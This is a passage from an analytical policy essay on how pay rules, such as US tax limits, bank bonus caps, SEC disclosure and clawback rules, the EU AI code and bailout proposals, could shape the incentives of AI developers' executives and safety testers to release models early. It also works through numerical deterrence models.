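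Section 162(m) of the tax code, which Congress passed in 1993, was much weaker than the promise. It covered only the chief executive and the four other highest-paid executives at listed companies, and it exempted performance-based pay, which usually included stock options. At the 35% corporate tax rate then in force, a company that raised an executive's salary from $1 million to $1.5 million paid $175,000 more in tax than if it had granted the same value in options.

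Rose and Wolfram's *Regulating Executive Pay* found that salaries bunched near $1 million after the law took effect. It found little sign that the law changed total pay or how closely pay followed performance. According to Murphy, some companies cut higher salaries to $1 million, but many others raised lower ones to that amount.

Murphy also blames the exemption in part for the 1990s boom in stock options, and has since written that the boom was largely an unintended result of laws meant to reduce chief executives' pay. If so, those laws may have increased risk-taking, since Shue and Townsend found that new options made companies' shares more volatile.

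The law seems to have moved some pay from salaries into bonuses and options. But institutional investors were also pressing for share-based pay, share prices were rising, and companies could usually grant options without recording an expense. Companies also gave many more options to ordinary employees, whose pay the limit never covered. The exemption probably added to the boom in options without being its main cause.

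Other companies paid the tax. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that the number of executives with salaries above $1 million rose from 563 in 2007 to 594 in 2010. Michael Doran, a tax scholar, told the University of Virginia School of Law that the lost deductions raise about $1 billion a year for the government, and that the cost falls mainly on investors and ordinary staff.

### After Congress removed the exemption

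In 2017 Congress ended the exemption for performance pay, except under contracts that already existed. If tax had been keeping salaries down, companies should then have moved some pay back into salaries.

Netflix almost immediately replaced the cash bonus of its content chief, Ted Sarandos, with salary. He had a salary of $1 million and a target bonus of $9 million for 2017, then a salary of $12 million and no cash bonus for 2018. But De Simone, McClure and Stomberg (2022) found little sign that companies in general cut executives' pay or moved away from performance pay.

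One possible reason is that investors had come to expect performance pay whatever its tax treatment. But the same law also cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which makes the limit's effect harder to isolate. Losing the deduction on $1 million of executive pay now cost a company $210,000 in extra tax instead of $350,000, so companies had less reason to care about the limit.

Congress has since closed some other gaps. The 2017 law added finance chiefs and made coverage permanent, so a company can't escape the limit by waiting until an executive leaves her post. For tax years beginning after 2025, companies must add up what an executive earns from every member of a corporate group. For years beginning after 2026, the limit will also cover the next five highest-paid employees. A company can still pay as much as it likes if it accepts the tax.

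### Why companies find it hard to change pay alone

A company might want to pay its staff more safely but be afraid to go first. Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, told the US inquiry into the 2008 crisis how Wall Street firms had reasoned: "this one's doing it, so how can I not do it". They expected staff to leave if they didn't do the same.

*The Case For Intervening In Bankers' Pay* (Thanassoulis, 2011) models how banks compete for traders. When one bank bids for a rival's traders, the rival has to pay more to keep them. The higher pay bill makes the rival less able to survive a bad year, and the bidder bears none of that added risk. This harm comes from how much banks pay, so it occurs even if each bank controls its traders' risk-taking perfectly.

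Banks' pay bills were large enough for this to matter. Shortly before the crisis, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each spent about half as much on pay in a year as their shareholders had invested. Thanassoulis estimates that pay can raise a financial institution's risk of default by a quarter.

Banks in the model prefer bonuses to salaries because they can pay smaller bonuses in a bad year. A strict bonus cap pushes them towards salaries, which makes them more fragile. A strict cap also can't be the best policy for a regulator who oversees only a few of the competing banks. A mild cap, set as a percentage of each bank's assets, works better.

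Suppose a bank with $200 billion in assets must pay its traders $1.5 billion in bonuses, because a rival with $100 billion in assets would pay that much to hire them. Capping bonuses at 1% of assets would limit the rival's bonus offer to $1 billion, which the larger bank could match with 0.5% of its assets. The rival could add some salary, but it would have to pay that salary even in a bad year, so its total offer would still be lower than before.

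Thanassoulis (2013), in *Bank Pay Caps, Bank Risk, and Macroprudential Regulation*, adds that such a cap would encourage banks to spread their money across more kinds of assets and would avoid the fall in lending that stricter capital rules might cause.

This argument does not fit AI developers well. They pay largely in shares, so a bidding war mostly dilutes existing shareholders and uses less of the cash a company needs to survive. Competition could do more harm by changing what researchers are rewarded for.

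### When competition changes what staff work on

In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) start from the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which a bonus for measurable work draws effort away from work that nobody can measure. They add competition for talent among employers who can't tell in advance who is talented. A company can attract the most productive people by paying heavily for measurable results, because those people expect to earn the most from such a contract.

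In a simplified example with invented numbers, an AI developer pays all its researchers $1 million. Half produce work worth $1.5 million and half produce work worth $0.5 million, so the company breaks even. A rival offers $400,000 plus $100,000 for each model improvement that goes into a product.

| | Improvements a year | Pay at the first company | Pay at the rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More productive researcher | 10 | $1.0 million | $1.4 million |
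| Less productive researcher | 4 | $1.0 million | $0.8 million |

The more productive researchers leave for the rival and the others stay. Under the new contract, those who leave spend less time on safety checks that nobody counts. If that costs the rival $50,000 per researcher, it still makes a profit of $50,000 on each. The first company now pays $1 million to people who produce half that, so it has to offer a similar bonus to win back those who left. Both companies end up offering bonuses that lead researchers to neglect safety checks, though neither would have done so without competition from the other.

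Banning these bonuses at both companies would solve the problem, but a ban at only one would send its most productive people to the other. Bénabou and Tirole find that a cap can restore the right balance, provided that employers don't attract talent in some even more wasteful way.

They also explain why companies make little use of deferred pay and clawbacks. Each company in the model would like to use more of both, but would be at a disadvantage unless its rivals did the same. *Bankers' Pay Structure And Risk* (Thanassoulis, 2011) likewise finds that competition makes it more expensive for banks to control risk-taking through deferral. This is a good argument for making deferral compulsory at all competing companies, though it is weaker if staff can leave for companies the rule doesn't cover.

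In the model, competition for workers does much less damage when they have the same talent but differ in how much they care about doing the unmeasured work well. Competing for people who care about safety may therefore be harmless, even if competing for the most productive engineers is harmful.

### Traders and others below the top

Sepe and Whitehead use the same logic to argue that regulating executives' pay does little about the people who take many of the risks. Nick Leeson and Bruno Iksil, two traders whose bets caused huge losses, were not executives. Leeson, who brought down Barings Bank in 1995, had earned a bonus of £130,000 on a salary of £50,000 two years earlier. Iksil, whose trades at JPMorgan lost up to $6.2 billion in 2012, had earned about $14 million over the previous two years.

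A trader can take a large gamble, collect a bonus while it looks profitable, and move to another bank before the losses appear. The new employer sees excellent results and can't tell whether they came from skill or risk. Even a cautious chief executive has to match what other banks offer traders, so regulating her pay won't change her traders' contracts.

Sepe and Whitehead support this with a study of US banks that one of them co-wrote. From 2003 to 2006, the market for talent largely determined what banks paid staff below the executive level, and this pay followed short-term results. Banks where pay followed short-term results more closely took more risk and lost more value in the crisis. But banks may have chosen such contracts because they were planning riskier business.

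They propose three changes.

- Regulators should look at pay across the whole market, including hedge funds and other firms that hire from banks.
- Some staff should have to take "garden leave" before joining a competitor, which means staying at home on salary but without a bonus. This would give losses time to appear.
- Banks should have to pay these staff partly in long-term equity, and a new employer should not be allowed to make up for losses that come from their earlier work.

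Britain has a milder version of the third idea. Under rules that took effect in 2017, a bank that replaces a recruit's lost bonus must be able to reduce or recover the replacement if the old employer finds misconduct.

Garden leave is harder to justify at AI developers. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some of its British researchers out of rival companies for up to a year on full pay, but California, where most American AI developers have their headquarters, bans nearly all non-compete agreements. Garden leave would also make it harder for staff who are worried about safety to move to a more careful company. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of differences over safety, and a long garden leave might have delayed or deterred them.

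### Do limits send people away or spread to other companies?

Companies predicted mass departures, but these don't seem to have happened at the rescued American firms or under the EU's bonus cap. Some people do leave when their pay is cut, though. After California began publishing city managers' pay in 2010, cities cut it by about 7% on average and the managers' quit rate rose by about 75%, according to Mas (2017).

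Pay practices also spread from lightly regulated firms to regulated ones. Bénabou and Tirole quote an account of investment banks losing people to hedge funds and private equity firms in the years before the crisis. The banks copied those firms' business activities and sometimes their pay. Trading on the banks' own account grew from less than 20% of their revenue in 1998 to 45% in 2006. Limiting only bankers' bonuses in those years might have sped up the departures.

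It is less clear whether a pay limit spreads to companies it doesn't cover. There are three ways it might.

**Imitation.** Boards compare their executives' pay with pay at similar companies, so a cap at some companies could lower the benchmark for the rest. Imitation can also push pay up, as the American tax limits show. Even boards that had been paying less treated $1 million as a suitable salary and three times the base amount as suitable severance.

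**Disclosure.** Publishing city managers' pay reduced it, but the pressure came from angry voters. A separate study by Mas found that chief executives' pay did not fall, and may have risen, when US companies first had to publish executives' pay in the 1930s. Executives who learn what their rivals earn can ask for the same.

**Shareholder votes.** Gross-ups are the clearest case of shareholders ending a pay practice without a legal ban. But shareholder votes also spread the pay practices investors prefer, and investors prefer pay that follows the share price.

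No study seems to have shown clearly that a cap at one group of companies lowered pay at others.

### The market for AI researchers

In 2025 Meta reportedly hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years, after he turned down half that amount. Dario Amodei said that summer that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individual employees, because doing so would be unfair to colleagues on the same pay scale. Many of its staff stayed anyway. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 64% of Meta's.

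Some of that was probably loyalty to a mission, but staying also turned out to be extremely profitable because Anthropic's shares rose steeply in value before the company listed.

Competition has also shortened the wait for equity. OpenAI used to make new staff work for a year before any of their equity vested. It cut this wait to six months in April 2025 and, according to press reports, removed it in December. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts this kind of change, since a company that makes staff wait loses recruits to one that doesn't. A rule requiring a longer wait only at OpenAI would therefore have made it harder for OpenAI to recruit.

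Researchers also change employers very quickly. In August 2025 at least two left Meta's new AI laboratory within weeks of joining and went back to OpenAI. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, also returned to OpenAI. Harm from a model could easily emerge after the people who built it had joined another company, as with Sepe and Whitehead's traders. The harm would usually be harder to trace to one person than in the traders' case, because hundreds of people work on a model.

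Some companies hire a start-up's leading staff without buying the start-up. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made coding software, and to hire its chief executive and about 40 others. According to press reports, half of the money went to investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired, an average of about $30 million each. A month earlier Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

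Companies mostly use these deals to hire people quickly and avoid a long merger review, but the deals would also help them get around a pay cap. A cap would apply to the packages Google gave its new staff, but probably not to money that founders receive for their shares in a start-up. A researcher who couldn't earn more at a large developer could leave, start a company and have the developer pay for her shares when it hired her back. Investors will fund such companies very early. Thinking Machines, for example, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had launched a product.

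### Which rules are hard to avoid?

A regulator can make each kind of workaround harder, but usually leaves another open.

| Workaround | Example | What makes it harder | What companies could still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relabelling pay | Role-based allowances at European banks | A limit on total pay, including equity and benefits | Offer perks that are hard to value |
| Raising fixed pay | Higher salaries under the EU bonus cap | A limit on total pay, or a clawback that covers salary | Offer more shares, if the limit leaves them out |
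| Paying through an affiliate | Payments from a water company's parent | Counting pay from the whole group and its owners | Buy shares in an employee's separate company |
| Moving people | Israeli banks' technology subsidiaries | Covering every company that competes for the same staff | Hire in another country |

A limit on total pay deals with the first two workarounds best, but it also gives staff the strongest reason to leave or find other rewards. In 2009, China limited chief executives' pay at companies owned by its central government. Bae, Gong and Tong (2023) found that pay fell, but executives then spent more on perks and took more of the companies' resources for themselves. The companies' performance eventually suffered.

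Deferral and clawback do not reduce the amount a company can offer, so they should drive away fewer people than a pay cap would. But they make an offer worth less to someone who is impatient or fears losing the money, and a rival the rule doesn't cover could exploit that. A new employer could also cancel much of the deterrent to risk-taking by paying a recruit for whatever she gave up.

A rule for AI developers would therefore need to cover private companies as well as listed ones, including start-ups that compete for the same researchers. It would also need to treat money paid for a founder's shares as pay when the main purpose is to hire her. A rule this broad would cover many small companies whose models pose little danger. A narrower rule could cover only people who decide whether to release the most capable models. Few employers offer such jobs, so these people would find it harder than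 other researchers to do the same work outside the rule.

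## Which pay rules reach AI developers now, and what has been proposed?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union seems to limit how much an AI developer can pay its staff, or to require their pay to depend on whether its models are safe. American securities and tax laws apply to some of these companies but mainly protect investors and taxpayers. The closest thing to a rule about pay and AI risk is a short passage in a voluntary European code.

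There are few proposals to change this. Some members of Congress want to rule out rescues of AI companies and payoffs for their executives. A more modest idea is for AI developers to pay cash to the staff who judge risk, so that raising an alarm doesn't cost them money.

| Rule | Which AI developers does it reach? | Would harm to outsiders cut anyone's pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay disclosure and shareholder votes | Listed companies | No, though shareholders could object |
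| Clawback under Rule 10D-1 | Listed companies | Only if the accounts were also wrong |
| Tax limit of $1 million | Listed companies | No |
| Limits on pay at charities | The OpenAI Foundation's own staff | No |
| Cap on pay charged to government contracts | Companies with certain contracts | No |
| Executive order on defence contractors | Possibly those with military contracts | No |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | It could, but the code doesn't require it |

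### What a stock market listing brings

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and, since November, Anthropic have shares listed on a US exchange. They must publish what they pay their top executives, let shareholders vote on it at least every three years, and adopt a clawback policy. OpenAI has none of these duties while its shares remain unlisted.

Recently listed companies can disclose less about executive pay only if their annual revenue is no more than $1.25 billion, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic therefore has to follow the full rules, which cover the chief executive, the finance chief and at least three others.

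The shareholder vote is only advisory, and at some companies one person can decide the result. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, according to the reporter Cory Weinberg, and Elon Musk's shares in SpaceX also carry extra votes.

The SEC's *Exchange Act Rule 10D-1* makes executives return pay only when their company has to correct its accounts. Suppose a model helps attackers do $2 billion of damage, and the developer promptly records what it expects to pay the victims. Its accounts are accurate, so its executives owe nothing back. If the developer hid the liability and later had to correct its accounts, its executives would have to return any performance pay that came from the false figures, because the company had misled investors.

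The rule leaves out equity that vests with time, so it probably doesn't cover Dario Amodei's 2025 RSUs at Anthropic, whose only conditions were time and the public offering. The rule also covers only pay that executives received while the company was listed. It probably does cover Musk's award at SpaceX, which depends partly on the company's market value.

The definition of an executive includes anyone who makes significant policy for the company, so it could cover a head of research who helps decide which models to release, but not most of the people who build and test them. According to the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, an exchange can delist a company that fails to enforce its pay-recovery policy. A similar rule with a safety trigger would therefore carry a serious penalty, at least for listed companies.

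### The one disclosure rule about risk

Another rule, Item 402(s) of the SEC's disclosure rules, has addressed almost exactly the right question about pay since 2010, but for shareholders' benefit. It requires a company to discuss how its pay affects risk-taking if the resulting risks are reasonably likely to do the company serious harm (The Advisors' Blog, *Key Steps for Your Compensation Risk Assessment*, 2025). Unlike most pay disclosure, it covers ordinary staff as well as executives.

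Many companies deal with the question internally and disclose nothing, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Enhancing Your Compensation Risk Review* (2024). An AI developer could honestly decide that it, too, had nothing to disclose. In the worked example of an early release, the public should want to wait if the chance of disaster is above 1.8%. A company could believe the chance was 5% and still conclude that serious harm to itself was not "reasonably likely", and its assessment would not count outsiders' losses.

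### Less disclosure ahead

The SEC proposed two sets of changes in 2026 that would reduce what companies publish about pay. As of early December, it does not appear to have adopted either.

The first proposal, from May, would treat every newly listed company as a smaller one for at least five years, whatever its value. According to Davis Polk, such a company would no longer have to explain in detail how it sets executives' pay, compare that pay with the company's performance or hold shareholder votes on it. Anthropic and SpaceX could qualify until 2031, although each was worth more than a trillion dollars when it listed. OpenAI could qualify too if it listed in 2027.

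The second, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), came out on 13 November. It would require companies to report the pay of only two executives, the chief executive and the finance chief. It would also abolish Item 402(s), according to K&L Gates' *A Change Is Gonna Come* (2026), though companies would still have to mention important pay-related risks elsewhere in their reports. The clawback rule would not change.

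Companies would also have more freedom to decide whether security costs count as pay. Alphabet could then leave its spending on Sundar Pichai's security, which made up most of his reported pay, out of its pay tables.

One part of the proposal would improve pay tables by also showing what executives' shares were worth when they vested and how much executives made from exercising options. The tables now value equity on the day of the grant, which made Amodei's 2025 awards look far smaller than they turned out to be. Investors had told the SEC that they struggled to follow an award from grant to payout, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

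If the SEC adopts the November proposal in 2027, companies will first have to follow the new rules in 2029. Until then, Item 402(s) is the only US rule for listed companies in general on whether their pay encourages risk, and the SEC wants to remove it.

### Charities and public benefit corporations

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, and American charities can pay their staff only a reasonable amount, which in practice means what similar organisations, including commercial ones, pay for similar work. An insider who receives too much owes a 25% tax on the excess, and 200% if she doesn't give it back. A charity also owes a 21% tax on any employee's pay above $1 million. If it pays someone $3 million, it owes $420,000.

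These rules barely apply to the people who build OpenAI's models. They work for OpenAI Group, a company in which the foundation held about 26% after the October 2025 restructuring. Pay from a company that a charity controls can count toward the 21% tax, but only for people the charity also employs. It is also unclear whether the foundation "controls" OpenAI Group for tax purposes, because it appoints the directors but holds well under half of the shares by value.

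Even if the reasonable-pay rule applied to OpenAI Group, it might not limit pay much. When competitors offer some researchers more than $100 million, a very large package can seem like the market rate.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which does not limit pay. Their directors must weigh the public benefit when making decisions, including those about pay. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not outsiders who are harmed, such as a hospital that loses its network to an attacker. At a listed company, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue.

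### Pay rules for government contractors

The US government limits how much of each employee's pay it will reimburse under contracts where it covers the company's costs. The limit was $671,000 for 2025. The company can pay more with its own money.

This matters little to AI developers because they mostly sell to the government at fixed prices, as they do to other customers. In June 2025, for instance, the Defense Department gave OpenAI a fixed-amount agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes. Such agreements generally fall outside the usual cost rules.

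President Trump went further in an executive order of 7 January 2026, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting*. It told the department to look for contractors that were performing badly while buying back shares or paying dividends. New contracts are to tie executives' bonuses to things like on-time delivery and higher production rather than to short-term financial measures such as free cash flow. The department can also freeze executives' salaries, apart from inflation adjustments, at a contractor that performs badly.

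The order could cover an AI developer with military contracts, though it mainly targeted companies that make weapons and equipment. It does not appear to have restricted pay at any AI developer. The order shows that a president can try to change the basis of executives' bonuses through contracts, without a new law. But its goals would suit AI developers poorly, because a bonus for on-time delivery gives executives a reason to release a model before testing is finished.

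### "Healthy risk culture" in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives companies one way to show they comply.

Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter promise to promote a "healthy risk culture" among the people responsible for managing these risks. One of several signs of such a culture that the chapter lists is "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence of staff" who assess and reduce risk, so that they have less reason to take excessive risks or bias their judgements.

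OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it, though it still has to obey the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

The passage has limited force because it is one example in a list and doesn't specify any form of pay. A company could point to other items on the list instead, such as staff surveys that find people comfortable raising concerns. But the Commission could reasonably ask a signatory why the people who test its models for danger would lose money if they delayed a release, though there is no public sign that it has done so.

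### Frontier AI laws and the White House Accord

The newer California and New York laws written specifically for the most capable models do not regulate pay. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Illinois's law and the Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, also seem to have no pay provisions.

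California's law offers some protection against developers using equity to silence staff. It protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it bars contracts that would stop them from reporting. If a developer threatened to cancel such an employee's shares for making a report, she would probably have a claim. But the law covers only some current employees, and it doesn't help when someone stays quiet because a delay would lower the share price.

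In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but does not appear to mention pay. Such a committee could examine whether the company's bonuses encourage early releases, but it is not required to.

### Congress and the promise of no rescue

The proposal in Congress that comes closest to regulating AI executives' pay is a resolution on bailouts, which Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced with 11 other House Democrats on 29 October 2026. It urges the government not to rescue insolvent AI companies and to rule out golden parachutes for their executives, according to Townhall (2026).

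The draft that circulated the day before, Casar (2026), goes beyond severance. It calls for senior executives to pay penalties and return their "ill-gotten gains", along with anything they bought with the money, including yachts, private aircraft and survival bunkers. This would apply to executives "found to have taken excessive risks" as well as those who broke the law. The clawback could be very broad, but the draft doesn't define an excessive risk or specify who would decide.

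The resolution only states the House's opinion, so it could not recover money from anyone. Townhall reports that Senator Adam Schiff planned to introduce a similar measure in the Senate after Thanksgiving. He does not appear to have filed it by early December, and nothing reported about it so far concerns pay.

Both texts have better prospects than they did in October. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Casar wants a vote early in the new Congress, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. He will have to reintroduce the resolution first.

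The idea also appeals to some conservatives. An opinion article in Townhall argues that investors and executives take more care when they don't expect the government to cover their losses. Hakenes and Schnabel's model of bank bonuses supports this, because shareholders in the model reward risk-taking more when they expect a rescue. But it is hard to make people believe the promise, since executives know that a future Congress could ignore the resolution in a financial crisis.

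Even a firm promise would do nothing about releases that hurt outsiders but leave the company solvent.

### Do AI developers already receive public support?

Governments have usually attached pay limits to public money, as in the rescues of 2008 and 2020. The strength of the case for limits at AI developers therefore depends partly on whether they already receive such money.

The argument became public in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" the company's investments in data centres. The government would promise to cover lenders' losses, which would let OpenAI borrow more cheaply. Friar then said the word had "muddied" her point, and Sam Altman wrote that the government should not bail OpenAI out if it failed.

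Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and in a letter to the White House that month she argued that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to rescue it. Her main evidence was a letter in which OpenAI asked the government to support the AI supply chain with tax credits and other measures, according to FedScoop's *Warren wants Trump White House to promise it won't bail out OpenAI*. She asked for details of any planned loans or credits, and for a promise not to rescue OpenAI or its competitors.

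Altman's position may be consistent with the request, because a tax credit for building factories is open to any company that builds one, and a company can want it without expecting a rescue. But such public support moves some of the cost of a failed investment from shareholders to taxpayers. Altman later offered the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI, according to the Townhall opinion article, which warns that a government that owns part of a company will be reluctant to let it fail.

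Others think the government has already begun rescuing AI companies. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that government contracts would give these companies steady income if private demand fell. They said Washington was protecting the industry "from all sorts of risk", according to Common Dreams' *Ocasio-Cortez Says 'We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout' of AI Industry*.

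Calling government software purchases a bailout stretches the word a long way. The government gets software for its money, and if every supplier counted as rescued, the case for limiting pay would apply to much of the economy. The label is more convincing if the government pays too much or buys mainly to keep a company in business.

Looser regulation may be a more important kind of support than money. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation. They consider a White House request of 12 November 2026 that federal agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents to be a covert bailout. The White House presented the request as an update of outdated rules, but Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer believe its real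 purpose is to protect AI developers from paying for attacks by their models.

Whatever the purpose, limits on liability would increase the incentive to take risks. The shareholder in the worked example, who stood to gain 20 or lose 100, would release at any chance of disaster below 16.7%. Suppose a limit on liability meant that she lost only 40. She would then release at any chance below

$$\frac{20}{20 + 40} \approx 33.3\%.$$

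The danger to the public would be the same, but she would accept twice the risk. This added risk-taking is a better reason than the cost to taxpayers for linking pay rules to public support. A government that shields developers from lawsuits could require executives in exchange to keep some of their pay at risk.

Loan guarantees would be the simplest form of support to attach pay conditions to, because Congress put similar conditions on airline loans in 2020. According to press reports in late 2025, OpenAI had talked with the administration about loan guarantees for chip factories.

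### Paying the people who judge risk in cash

AI developers generally pay the staff who test models for dangers much as they pay everyone else, with a large part in equity. If a tester's findings delay a release, the shares may fall. A tester with $2 million of shares would lose $200,000 if her report led to a 10% fall. Some people who work on AI safety therefore propose that developers pay these employees the same amount in cash.

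There are precedents for keeping the people who check a company from profiting from its results. US auditors can't own shares in the companies they audit. EU law requires banks to base the pay of risk and compliance staff on how well they do their own jobs, regardless of the results of the business they check. Anthropic's trustees get cash and no shares. The experiment with Indian loan officers suggests that money can change how risky something looks to the person assessing it.

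Critics have several objections.

- **Credibility.** Colleagues may take a warning more seriously if the person who gives it stands to lose money. That may well be true, but the same loss also makes people less likely to give the warning. A company that believes its testers only when they hurt themselves financially has a deeper problem with how it makes decisions.
- **Belonging.** Testers with the same pay as everyone else may seem more like colleagues and less like outside inspectors, so managers may listen to them more. Different pay could isolate them.
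- **Cost.** If 1,000 employees each get $600,000 a year in equity, replacing it with cash costs $600 million. But few employees judge risk for a living. For 50 of them the bill would be $30 million, which Anthropic could easily afford.
- **Who counts.** A company would have to define the role, and moving in or out of it would become harder. The definition might also leave out the executives who make the final decision.
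- **Whether anyone listens.** Testers may already be raising the alarm, with executives ignoring them. Paying the testers differently would not help with that.

The objections about credibility and belonging deserve some weight, but at least one person who has raised them still favours cash on balance. Cash seems right for people whose main job is to judge risk, because it removes an obvious conflict of interest and the company loses little if the idea fails.

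Cash pay would be less effective for people who already own a lot of equity. If a long-serving tester has $5 million in shares, paying next year's salary in cash would leave nearly all of her conflict of interest in place. To remove it, she would have to sell the shares or hand control of them to someone else, and Anthropic's lockup currently prevents its staff from selling most of theirs. New testers paid in cash would miss out if the shares rose tenfold and made their colleagues rich, so the company might have to pay them more from the start.

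Some people would go further and stop paying equity to any technical staff, so that more of the people who understand the models could judge them without a financial stake. That would be far more expensive. Others suggest special shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial, though someone would have to decide when that had happened. Another idea is to replace testers' salaries with a large prize if events prove them right. That would exclude anyone who can't live without a salary, and a catastrophe that proved a tester right might also prevent the prize from being paid.

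Academics and think tanks seem to have published very little on how AI developers should pay their people, though they have written a lot about bankers' pay. Most proposals for regulating AI developers concern testing, reporting and liability. Logue and colleagues' proposal to fine negligent bankers five years' pay is probably the most detailed plan that a legislature could adapt, but the fine applies when a bank fails or is rescued. A version for AI developers would need a trigger based on harm to the public.

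## Would such rules change decisions at an AI developer?

A limit on annual pay would barely affect the people who decide when Anthropic trains and releases its models. At the offering price, the seven co-founders' shares were worth $139 billion, or nearly $20 billion each, according to Varghese's *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic's IPO?* (2026). Dario Amodei's $18 million of pay for 2025 was about 0.1% of his stake, so losing all of it would have cost him less than an eight-cent fall in the share price.

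The price moves by far more than that. Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei's 1.3% stake therefore lost roughly $9 billion on paper.

A rule on new awards would matter more to recent recruits, who have little other wealth in the company, than to the founders. To affect the founders much, a rule would have to cover shares they already own. They got most of those shares by starting the company, so taking them away would be more like a fine than a limit on pay, and a legislature would probably have to require proof of wrongdoing.

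### Why losing every share may not be enough

The executive in the opening example owns shares worth 100. An early release has a 90% chance of adding 20 to their value and a 10% chance of making them worthless, so she expects to gain 8. A law that took away all her shares after a disaster would not change her expected gain, because the shares would already be worthless.

Forfeiture does make a difference if the company survives. Suppose the same disaster harms outsiders by 1,000 but lowers the value of her shares by only 10, perhaps because the victims can't prove what caused their losses. She then expects to gain 17 with no rule and 8 if she would forfeit everything. So forfeiture can make any disaster as bad for her as a bankruptcy, but no worse.

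If she cares only about her average result, either a penalty that takes more than 80 from wealth she holds outside the company or a limit that keeps her gain below about 11 would make her wait.

| Rule | Company after a disaster | Her gain if it goes well | Her loss if it goes badly | Expected result | She releases if the chance of disaster is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Collapses | 20 | 100 | +8 | 16.7% |
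| Forfeiture of all her shares | Collapses | 20 | 100 | +8 | 16.7% |
| None | Survives | 20 | 10 | +17 | 66.7% |
| Forfeiture of all her shares | Survives | 20 | 100 | +8 | 16.7% |
| Penalty of 80 from other wealth | Collapses | 20 | 180 | 0 | 10% |
| Limit of 11 on her gain | Collapses | 11 | 100 | −0.1 | 9.9% |

A court could not collect a penalty of 80 from someone like Amodei unless he had far more money elsewhere. He sold shares for about $280 million in the offering, which is 1.4 on the scale of the example, and another 80 would be about $16 billion.

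Even these rules would leave her far more willing to take risks than the public, which should want her to wait if the chance of disaster is above 1.8%. For her to use the same threshold, the penalty would have to be 1,000, the full harm to outsiders. A limit on her gain would have to be below 2, which would also leave her little reason to work on good releases.

### Caution, detection and disasters that leave nobody to punish

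Most people dislike large losses more than the calculation assumes. Economists often model this by assuming that every doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to her, whether it goes from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. Such an executive would wait even without a rule if she had less than about 46 outside the company. If she had 60, she would release, but a penalty of 5 would be enough to stop her. If she had 200, the penalty would have to be about 32.

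So a fairly small penalty could change the mind of a cautious executive who was already close to waiting. The model also suggests that founders take more risk as they sell shares and put the money elsewhere, which is an argument for making them keep most of their shares. But it probably overstates their fear of a loss, because a person with $280 million in the bank can live very comfortably after losing the rest of a fortune.

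A penalty also has to be likely. If the authorities would trace a disaster to the risk-neutral executive only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 160 instead of 80. If they would do so one time in five, it would have to exceed 400. Since nobody can pay more than she has, better detection is often more useful than a bigger penalty. It helps most when the company survives, because then the threat of losing all her shares lowers her expected gain from 17 to 12.5 if she has an even chance of being caught, and to 8 if she is certain to be.

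A penalty can't deter an executive if the disaster would kill her or destroy the courts, because she would lose everything anyway. A limit on her gain would still have some effect because it applies when the release goes well, as would a rule that blocked the release.

Amodei would object to the whole example because it treats the chance of disaster as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice and says careful developers can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

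If care does reduce the risk, the choice of rule matters in another way. Suppose better safeguards would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%. They would be worth 6 to the shareholder, since

$$0.05 \times (20 + 100) = 6,$$

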